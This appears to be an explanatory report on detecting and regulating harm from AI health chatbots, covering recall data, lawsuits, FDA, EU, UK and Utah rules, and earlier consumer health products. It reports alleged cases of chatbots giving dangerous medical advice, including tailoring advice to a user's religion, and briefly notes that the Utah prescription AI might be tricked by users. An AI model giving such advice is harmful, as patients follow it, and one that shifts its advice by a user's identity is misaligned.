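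In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices they identified, 22 appeared in neither. Someone must have found those faults another way, perhaps through the makers' own checks. Problems with how people used the recalled devices were reported most often, ahead of software faults. This matters for health assistants too, because the Oxford experiment found that people got much less from a chatbot than its performance when tested alone would suggest.

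Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it. This doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls, because companies that test their products may differ in other ways. The analysis also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, and a company would normally correct a chatbot with an update.

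### What a chatbot would need at each step

| Step | Prescription drug | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting the product | The doctor usually knows what the patient took | The doctor has to ask, and the patient has to remember and mention it |
| Reporting the harm | Manufacturers have a duty to report | Any duty depends largely on whether the law treats the product as a device |
| Identifying the version | The packet gives the name, dose and batch | Someone has to save the conversation, the model version and its settings |
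| Counting users | Prescriptions and insurance claims give an estimate | The company has the figures and chooses what to publish |
| Searching health records | Insurance claims show who got the drug | A conversation produces no claim |

The first step can be difficult even when the harm is unusual. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a published case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and the poisoning put him in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to tell them. They never saw the conversation, so they couldn't establish what ChatGPT had told him.

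Bromide poisoning at least makes doctors look for a source. Harm from advice that delays care is much harder to detect, because people often wait too long without consulting a chatbot. Suppose 10,000 people in a region get treatment late for a heart attack each year, and chatbots add another 150. Chance alone could move the yearly total by about 200 in either direction, so nobody looking at the total would notice the increase. Doctors would very quickly notice 150 bromide poisonings in the same region.

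The person harmed may not suspect the chatbot either. If it told them a symptom was harmless, they may later blame bad luck or a slow doctor. DeVerna and colleagues argue that no record of such advice exists outside the company's systems. This is slightly overstated, since Roy Chowdhury and Garimella got thousands of health conversations from users who shared their chat histories. But they sought out and paid for these conversations, and emergency doctors have no comparable routine for obtaining them.

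Even a saved conversation may not let an investigator reproduce the fault. MAUDE has fields for a device's model and lot number, and for whether the manufacturer examined it, but a chatbot's reply can also depend on hidden instructions, earlier conversations and connected records. Pu and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't document its consumer settings in enough detail for outsiders to recreate them. They tested GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in April 2026, and by August it was no longer available there. OpenAI's release notes help show which model was in use on a given date, but not what else shaped a particular answer.

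Chatbots have an advantage over pills because users may come back and describe what happened. A company could search for messages such as "I ended up in hospital" and compare them with the chatbot's earlier replies, if it still has them. This would find some harms that no doctor had connected with the chatbot, but it would miss users who never came back or didn't mention the outcome.

### Case reports, lawsuits and warnings

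For now, most public evidence of harm from chatbots' medical advice comes from individual cases. Doctors publish some, and collections such as the AI Incident Database gather others, largely from the news. These sources can show that a type of harm is possible, but they over-represent dramatic cases and can't show how common that harm is.

Several people have also sued OpenAI. A former pastor in Florida alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (July 2026). OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals. Pu and colleagues mention an allegation, apparently from the same case, that ChatGPT adapted its health advice to the user's religious identity. If the allegation is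 true, a tester who sent the same question from a new account would probably not have seen the same reply.

In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another suit blames ChatGPT's treatment advice for a man's mental health crisis (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

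These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. But lawsuits can make evidence public, as the Baycol litigation did with the internal documents that the company's critics relied on. Conversation logs could be just as informative in chatbot cases, particularly if they show what the user asked and what the company's safeguards did.

ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026. In one test, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode over a patient's shoulder blade during surgery, which could cause burns, according to ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. ECRI draws on investigations, reporting databases and its own tests, so the ranking is an informed judgement about risk, not a count of injuries. It covers only general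 chatbots and excludes products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

People who want to report a problem may not know where to send the report. ECRI's *AI Resources* includes a guide that explains how to report problems with AI-enabled devices and how to tell whether a device uses AI. Correcting a product that people use at home can be just as difficult. The fourth hazard on ECRI's list is the failure to tell people about recalls of the diabetes devices they use at home.

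### What companies say about their own monitoring

Companies publish more about testing their assistants before release than about what they find afterwards. OpenAI says its models for health conversations get dedicated training and that physicians help evaluate them, as Pu and colleagues note. Microsoft has said it will learn from real users during its phased rollout of Copilot Health. Neither company appears to publish how it looks for suspected injuries, how many it has learned of or how many it has investigated.

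DeVerna and colleagues want companies to disclose which health conversations they flag internally, and want harmful exchanges to be reported and investigated much as suspected drug side effects are. But a company reporting on itself decides which cases count as harm, and one that searches harder may look worse than a competitor that doesn't search at all. They therefore also recommend giving independent researchers direct access to the products. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but DeVerna and colleagues say compliance has fallen well short of the law.

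## What must a company prove before it sells health advice from an AI?

Americans can already choose among several AI health assistants, none of which the FDA has authorised as a medical device. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). By September the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices containing AI, according to the trade outlet MedTech Dive, but none with generative AI, which composes text or images. OpenAI and Microsoft could launch their assistants without a review because US law requires evidence that software is safe and effective only if the software is a medical device, and whether it is one depends mainly on its intended use.

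### What a disclaimer can do

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent or mitigate disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains an exception that Congress made in 2016 for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The same program can therefore fall under different rules depending on whether a company sells it as a fitness coach or as a tool for managing diabetes.

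FDA regulations define a product's intended use by the company's objective intent, which the agency can infer from advertisements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. The company's own description does not settle the question. A notice that an assistant is not for diagnosis or treatment counts as evidence of intent and may help the company in a dispute with the agency or an injured user, but it can't override an advertisement that promises a diagnosis. The notice is also not evidence that the advice is safe, and someone with chest pain may never read it.

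Martin, a student fellow at Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that ChatGPT Health's intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, so the FDA should act against it as an unregulated device. A company in this position could cite an older FDA policy on mobile apps, which says the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that uses a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. A chatbot that reads a user's medical records and answers any question does much more than that, and the FDA has not said whether the policy covers it.

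### The guidance of January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the FDA revised two guidance documents. The agency uses guidance, which isn't binding, to tell companies how it interprets the law and when it plans to enforce it. The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes this large, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

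Under its policy on general wellness products, the FDA does not intend to check whether a product is a device if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses little risk. An app's maker may claim that healthy habits help people live well with type 2 diabetes, but not that the app treats obesity. The agency also won't enforce the duty to report injuries for these products. It says that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or works.

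The revised policy lets wearable devices estimate blood pressure or blood sugar for wellness purposes. A product loses this protection if its advertising, interface or functions include treatment guidance, prompts for specific medical action or claims of clinical accuracy. It may suggest seeing a professional but may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this restriction to confuse people, who will learn that they should seek advice but not why.

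The FDA wrote these limits for products with sensors, so it is unclear how strictly they apply to a chatbot. Microsoft calls Copilot Health a wellness product, but an assistant that explains symptoms and suggests what care to seek would have trouble staying within the limits. An assistant that stayed within them could not warn a user that a high glucose reading might mean ketoacidosis, one of the emergencies that ChatGPT Health sometimes missed in the Mount Sinai test.

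The other document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), covers software that helps someone make a medical decision. Congress exempted this software from device law if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional.
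- It lets that professional check the reasons for a recommendation instead of relying on it.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third condition, and the FDA states in the document that such software meets the definition of a device. The same list of likely diagnoses can therefore be exempt when it is shown to a doctor but count as a device function when it is shown to a patient. The difference is reasonable because a doctor is better able to notice a bad suggestion.

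The FDA left the details for patients' software to its existing policies, including those on wellness and apps. It also listed its policy on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which it had withdrawn on 7 January, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). That policy was still listed when the agency reissued the guidance on 29 January. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, includes consumer tools among the subjects missing from the new guidance.

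Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said on television that companies can offer software that is "simply providing information" without FDA regulation unless they claim it is medical grade (Fox Business, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* reports that he said of ChatGPT and Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion", but promised to guard against major safety concerns. The FDA thus regards software that advises patients as a device but has shown little interest in enforcing the rules against chatbots. An interview doesn't bind the agency, and by August it had an acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas.

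### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA has asked for outside advice several times since 2025. In September 2025 it requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which data to collect and what should trigger a new assessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It also asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression. RAPS's *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots* reports that some advisers thought patients could use it while waiting to see a clinician, and others worried about misdiagnosis.

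In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is not guidance and does not propose new policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices. This is the most important question for makers of consumer assistants.

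*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently an AI acts and how serious a wrong answer could be. A company would test its product on benchmarks, then confirm the results clinically, for instance with standardised patients or by running the AI silently alongside normal care. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether software for patients is riskier because they are less able to judge an answer. The agency asks about conversations that become more directive as they go on, and treats both too much and too little urgency as possible dangers.

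These questions address the problems that the Oxford and Mount Sinai researchers found better than the suggested checks after release do. Lenz lists repeated benchmarks, clinicians' reviews of sample replies and monitoring for declining performance. These are all process measures, so a company could do all three without learning that a user advised to stay at home had died.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it. According to MedTech Dive, a pilot programme called TEMPO already lets some companies collect data from real use without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments,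 but the FDA has not yet turned it into rules.

### If the product is a device

A company can bring a device to market by three main routes. For 510(k) clearance, it must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials.

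Most AI devices have reached the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route. Clearance means a device is about as safe and effective as an older one, so it doesn't establish that patients do better with either. The first health chatbot would probably need the De Novo route, because the FDA hasn't authorised a comparable generative AI device. Later chatbots could then be compared with the first, so whatever evidence the FDA accepted from that company could set the standard for its competitors.

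Companies rarely have to supply data on patients' outcomes. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 691 AI devices. Only six summaries reported a randomised trial and only three reported patient outcomes, though the FDA may have seen data that the summaries omit. Most of these devices help radiologists, who can overrule them, whereas an AI that advises people at home has no professional to catch its mistakes.

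Device law also allows for models that change every few months. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a triage assistant to switch to a new model if that model misses no more emergencies than the old one on a fixed set of private cases. A change outside the plan may need a new review, and a plan can't add a new purpose such as prescribing.

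Such a plan is harder to write for a company that builds on somebody else's model, because the company may not know what the next version will change. The FDA has suggested that developers of the underlying models could file confidential information with the agency. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the company selling the device would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

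### Advertising an assistant as "more accurate than doctors"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising whether or not the product is a medical device. A company must have evidence for a claim before making it, although the FTC does not approve advertisements in advance. For health claims, the FTC expects competent and reliable scientific evidence, meaning research that qualified experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. In its 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, the FTC says that claims of a health benefit generally need randomised controlled trials in people. It has applied its rules to health apps as well as pills.

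The FTC judges an advertisement by what reasonable consumers would take it to mean, so a company can't correct a misleading headline in small print. If a company advertises a home assistant as "more accurate than doctors", most readers will assume that the claim describes the product on sale, used by people like them for ordinary complaints, and that "doctors" includes their own.

To support that claim, the company would need to test the current version with such people, compare it with doctors working as they normally do, and use a reference standard good enough to show who was right. Microsoft's result in *Science* would not be enough, because it comes from a different system and a simulation. A high HealthBench score wouldn't be enough either, because in the Oxford experiment, a model's performance by itself poorly predicted its users' performance.

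A good study of diagnostic accuracy might support the claim without a trial of health outcomes, because accuracy is a process measure. If the advertisement also implied that users recover faster, the company would need evidence of that too. The Kenyan trial gives reason not to infer faster recovery from diagnostic accuracy.

The company could make a narrower claim, such as "In a study of published hospital cases, our research system named the correct diagnosis more often than general physicians working alone". Even if true, this claim could mislead in an advertisement for a different product, so the company would have to make clear that the assistant on sale was not tested in the study.

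Accuracy claims also affect a product's legal status. A company that advertises its assistant as more accurate than doctors gives the FDA strong evidence that the product is intended for diagnosis. A competitor with a vaguer slogan and no evidence of accuracy is more likely to keep its status as a wellness product. Companies therefore have a reason to publish claims of outperforming doctors as research and describe their consumer products modestly, as Microsoft and OpenAI have mostly done.

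### The European Union and Britain

EU law also starts from the maker's intended purpose, judged partly from promotional material. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It belongs in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as one based on an assistant's advice about chest pain could. From class IIa upwards, an independent certification organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale. The company needs a clinical evaluation, though not necessarily a randomised trial, and must keep collecting clinical data once the product is on sale. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the classification of software.

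OpenAI left the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of its January launch of ChatGPT Health, but people there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms. Strict rules for medical products do little to protect patients who use a general chatbot instead.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The duties cover AI medical devices that a notified body must assess and, separately, systems for emergency patient triage. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Medical device law applies in the meantime.

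Great Britain still uses device regulations from 2002, based on older EU rules. Much medical software falls into the lowest class, for which makers declare compliance themselves and register the product with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. The MHRA is more direct than the FDA about disclaimers. Under its software guidance, a company can't rely on a statement that its product isn't a medical device if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

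Britain's advertising code requires evidence for objective health claims, including trials on people where relevant. It also bars advertisers from offering specific advice, diagnosis or treatment for conditions that need medical supervision, unless a suitably qualified professional supervises it. An advertisement for an unsupervised AI assistant could break this rule even if its accuracy claims were true.

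### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

American states regulate the practice of medicine, and their approaches to AI differ. California prohibits companies from implying that an AI's advice comes from a licensed health professional. Illinois does not allow AI to provide therapy by itself. Texas and Wyoming have waived some rules for AI companies, Perrone reports, and lawmakers in other states have proposed licensing medical AI.

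Utah has gone furthest in letting an AI do a doctor's work. In January 2026 it allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with a chatbot. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The programme began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs.

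The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the conditions. The arrangement lasts 12 months, and either side can end it early. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state. Each month it reports how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how often doctors agreed. Injured patients can still sue. Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising without permission, so it can't easily present the state's tolerance as approval.

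Doctronic must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but a hospital that treats a bleeding ulcer in a patient taking a blood thinner may never contact the company.

Doctors review the first 250 AI prescriptions in each drug class before full automation, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*. This should reveal common mistakes. But by the rule of three, even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Doctors reviewing a record can also miss a danger that the patient has not mentioned.

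After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to users who deliberately try to trick it. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases.

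The state published more figures in May. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second review raised this to 97% (Yesil, 2026, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*).

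The first figure means the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions in every 100 requests against the reviewing doctor's judgment. According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and most disagreements involved little risk. This is encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent evaluation. Agreement also can't show whether patients took their medicines more reliably or had fewer side effects than people who went to a doctor.

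Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter in April asking for the programme to stop. They warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), and the programme continued. The state later tightened requirements on health records and continuity of care, and removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list. In July doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but Doctronic expected to fully automate them soon.

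Utah can waive only its own rules. Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. They would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

### One assistant under each set of rules

Suppose a company wants to sell an assistant to adults at home. Users type their symptoms, and the assistant names possible causes and advises how soon to see a doctor. No professional checks its replies. The table gives the main requirements under each regulatory regime as of December 2026. None of these regimes requires the company to prove that its assistant is better than a doctor, unless the company advertises that claim.

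| Regime | Before sale | After sale | In advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, if the FDA does not enforce device rules | No evidence for the FDA | No enforced duty to report injuries to the FDA | Competent and reliable scientific evidence for health claims (FTC) |
| US, as a device | Probably a De Novo application with evidence of safety and effectiveness | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions; possible review of changes outside an approved plan | The same FTC standard; claims must match the authorised use |
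| Utah, if it also renews prescriptions | An agreement with the state that includes safeguards and doctors' reviews | Monthly data, complaints and known harms | No mention of the agreement without permission |
| EU device law | Clinical evaluation and assessment by a notified body | Continued collection of clinical data; reports of serious incidents | No misleading claims about what the device can do |
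| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Monitoring and incident reports from the same dates | No separate standard of evidence for health claims |
| Great Britain | Clinical evaluation and registration; outside assessment above the lowest class | Monitoring plan; reports of serious incidents | Evidence for health claims, from trials on people where relevant; no unsupervised advice on conditions that need medical supervision |

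## What became of earlier consumer products that claimed expert skill?

Companies were selling the public substitutes for expert judgment well before ChatGPT. Babylon Health had a symptom chatbot, 23andMe sold genetic reports, and two phone apps rated the danger of moles. Apple offered watch alerts about irregular heartbeats, and DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer". These products are all old enough to show whether public use ever confirmed or refuted the companies' claims.

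### Babylon's exam result

In June 2018 Babylon, a London company that also sold video appointments with doctors, announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions from the final exam for British general practitioners (GPs). The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%, according to MobiHealthNews' *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*. A pass mark is the minimum a new GP needs, so exceeding it doesn't show that the AI beat the average GP. The Royal College of General Practitioners does not publish past papers, and Babylon used publicly available sample questions instead.

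Babylon also tested the AI and seven primary care doctors on 100 vignettes. The AI scored 80% and the doctors between 64% and 94%, according to Digital Health's *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018). On the most common conditions, the AI scored 98% and the doctors between 52% and 99%. At best, these results put the AI within the doctors' range. They don't support the phrase "more accurate than a GP" in ITPro's headline, *Doctors reject AI chatbot that is 'more accurate than a GP'*.

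Coiera (2018) criticized Babylon's paper in *Paper Review* within two days of its publication. Later that year he, Hamish Fraser and David Wong wrote to *The Lancet* that the AI might do significantly worse than doctors. Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* reported that one of their objections was that doctors, rather than lay users, had typed in the symptoms. The Oxford experiment later showed that who enters the symptoms can make a large difference.

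Babylon's chatbot was already in public use, but the best-known examples of its bad advice came from David Watkins, a cancer doctor who tested it in his own time and posted the results online. In 2020 Babylon called him a troll and said his roughly 2,400 tests had found 20 genuine errors. That December, the MHRA told Watkins it shared his concerns. The rules still let Babylon register the chatbot in the lowest risk class.

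Gilbert and colleagues, most of whom worked for Babylon's competitor Ada Health, also tested Babylon's app, along with seven other symptom apps, on 200 vignettes for a 2020 paper in *BMJ Open*. Babylon's app listed the right condition among its first three suggestions in 32% of cases, compared with 82% for GPs. Ada's app did best of the eight, so readers had reason to be wary, but the result suggests that Babylon's 80% had depended heavily on the cases and scoring Babylon chose.

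Babylon went public in New York in 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. It ran out of money in 2023, when its American business closed and its British one went into administration. It had never published a comparison of outcomes for patients who followed its chatbot's advice and patients who saw a doctor.

### Genetic reports without validation

23andMe began selling a saliva test in 2007. In November 2013 the FDA noted in a warning letter that the company's website advertised "health reports on 254 diseases and conditions". The agency told the company to stop marketing the test until it had authorisation.

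The FDA wanted evidence that 23andMe's laboratory read DNA correctly (analytical validation) and that the results were accurate about the person's health (clinical validation). After more than 14 meetings and hundreds of emails, the FDA still had no assurance that the company had validated its test in either way, according to passages quoted in Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013). More than five years after sales started, some studies were unfinished and others had not begun (Comstock, *FDA tells 23andMe to stop, get clearance*). 23andMe (2013) acknowledged that it had not met the FDA's expectations.

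Hundreds of thousands of people had bought the test by then, but their purchases didn't show whether it was accurate. A healthy 35-year-old who learns that she has a raised risk of heart disease can't tell whether the report is right. Even if she develops the disease at 70, she still won't know, because many people with an ordinary risk do too. Some errors could also have been dangerous. The FDA worried that a false alarm about the BRCA genes, which affect the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, might lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery.

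23andMe won FDA authorisation fairly quickly once it narrowed its claims and supplied data. In February 2015 the FDA authorised a test for one inherited condition, Bloom syndrome, after the company had checked the test's accuracy on samples from known carriers and shown that ordinary people understood the results. The FDA authorised reports on the risk of ten diseases in 2017, and a test for three BRCA variants in 2018. More than 1,000 BRCA variants are known, so a negative result does not rule out a dangerous variant. 23andMe got its evidence of accuracy from laboratory comparisons, which it could have run before selling any kits.

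### Photographing moles

The apps MelApp and Mole Detective used a photo taken by the user to rate a mole's risk of being melanoma as low, medium or high. In February 2015 the FTC accused their marketers of claiming without adequate evidence that the apps could detect melanoma, even in its early stages. MelApp's maker had also advertised the app's accuracy as scientifically proven, according to the FTC's announcement of the final order.

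The apps had been on sale for at least three years, MedCity News reported. MelApp's maker had to pay $17,963 (Thibault, 2015), which is unlikely to deter a large company. More importantly, the settlements required clinical testing in humans to back any future claim to detect melanoma, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Settles with Health App Marketers for Unsubstantiated Melanoma Detection Claims*.

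Wolf and colleagues had already tested four such apps, which they did not name, on photographs of 60 melanomas and 128 harmless growths (*JAMA Dermatology*, 2013). Three of the apps each rated at least 30% of the melanomas as no cause for concern. The fourth, which sent each photograph to a dermatologist, missed about 2%.

Later apps did better, though not well enough to rely on. Freeman and colleagues reviewed nine studies of six apps in the *BMJ* in 2020. SkinVision, which had the most evidence, caught 80% of cancerous or precancerous growths and wrongly flagged 22% of the others. If 1,000 people used an app this accurate and five had melanoma, it would find four, miss one and alarm 219 people who didn't have it. Many of the studies used photographs taken by professionals, so the apps might do worse with users' own.

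### What Apple learned from 419,297 people

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, often comes and goes without symptoms. Apple developed software that looks for it in pulse readings from its watch, and paid for a study led by Stanford researchers to test the alerts before releasing them to every owner. The study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Stanford Medicine, 2019).

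People joined through an app, using a phone and watch they already owned, and Healio (2019) reports that 419,297 enrolled in eight months. Anyone whose watch sent an alert was supposed to have a video visit with a study doctor. The study then mailed them an electrocardiogram (ECG) patch, which records the heart's electrical activity for up to a week, unless they needed urgent care or had another reason to leave the study. Most people who got an alert never had this ECG check.

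| Stage | People | Share of those with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the study | 419,297 | |
| Got an irregular-pulse alert | 2,161 | 100% |
| Attended the first video visit | 945 | 44% |
| Got an ECG patch | 658 | 30% |
| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 | 21% |
| Had atrial fibrillation on the patch | 153 | 7% |

The last row comes from the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*. Of the 450 people with usable patches, 34% had atrial fibrillation. Another 1,711 people got an alert but had no usable patch, so the true share among everyone alerted could in principle be anywhere from 7% to 86%, depending on what their patches would have shown.

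Apple's supporters usually cite the results for people who got another alert while wearing the patch. In 84% of these cases, the ECG showed atrial fibrillation at that moment. This figure tests the software much better than the 34% does, because the patch arrived days after the first alert and the irregular rhythm could have stopped by then. The confidence interval of 76% to 92% implies that the 84% comes from fewer than 100 people in a study of more than 400,000.

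Studies of this kind normally lose people between the alert and the check. TCTMD's *Large Smartwatch Study Confirms AF in Most Patients Who Seek Care* reports that a smartwatch study called mAF-App II flagged 12,244 people, of whom 5,227 (43%) saw a clinician about it. Almost the same share attended the first visit in Apple's study. Some people who left Apple's study had still acted on the alert. Of 1,376 people who answered a survey after 90 days, 57% had contacted a healthcare provider outside the study (MacRumors' *Stanford Medicine Publishes Results of Apple Heart Study* (2019)).

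The study could not measure how many cases the watch missed, because only people with an alert got an ECG patch. This verification bias also affects tests on moles. MedTech Dive reported that many participants who had no alert were later diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. If a week's ECG would have found the condition in 0.5% of those without an alert, that would be about 2,100 people, nearly as many as got alerts. At that rate, posting patches to a random 2,000 people without alerts would have turned up about ten cases, enough for a rough estimate.

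Participants were also younger than the people most at risk. Their average age was 41, according to *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, whereas atrial fibrillation mainly affects older people. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) discusses a newer trial in people who had recently had a stroke. The number of cases the watches detected depended largely on how long each episode lasted and how long patients wore the watch.

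### Finding more disease without preventing more strokes

An accurate alert helps only if it leads to treatment that prevents a stroke, and the usual treatment, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding. Researchers have since run randomised trials of whether looking for atrial fibrillation is worthwhile.

In the Dutch EQUAL trial, 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke either wore an Apple Watch for six months or had standard care. Doctors newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the standard-care group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026). The two groups had similar numbers of cardiovascular events, but the trial was far too small to detect a difference in strokes.

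The British AMALFI trial mailed ECG patches to half of 5,040 older people. The patches modestly increased diagnoses over the following years, and strokes occurred in 2.7% of those who were sent a patch and 2.5% of those who weren't (American College of Cardiology's *AMALFI* (2025)). This doesn't show that screening is useless, because the trial was small. By the formula used for the Kenyan trial, detecting a fall in strokes from 2.5% to 2.0% would take about 13,800 people per group, more than five times as many as in each of AMALFI's groups.

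Heartline could come closer to an answer. Apple and Johnson & Johnson enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over and randomly assigned three in four to use a watch. *The Heartline Experience* (2025) reports that 86% were still using the study's app at least weekly after two years, which shows that a consumer study can keep in touch with people if it is designed to. The study finished in January 2025, and its investigators planned to present the results in March 2026. In October, however, Stump, Brügger and Badertscher (2026) still described it as unpublished in *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs in the Era of Smart Devices?* Eight years after Apple released its smartwatch alerts, they knew of no published trial that had tested whether such alerts reduce strokes.

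### A robot lawyer that nobody compared with lawyers

DoNotPay called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered to write legal documents and guide people through lawsuits. Its website displayed praise that it attributed to the *Los Angeles Times*, but FTC commissioner Andrew Ferguson pointed out that the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosted for young people.

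In September 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The final order required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 (FTC, 2025). DoNotPay may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence.

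DoNotPay settled without admitting liability. A spokesperson said the complaint concerned a few hundred customers out of millions, and services the company had long since discontinued, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC charged the company with making unsubstantiated claims, which did not require showing that the service was worse than a lawyer, so the case did not establish how good the documents were.

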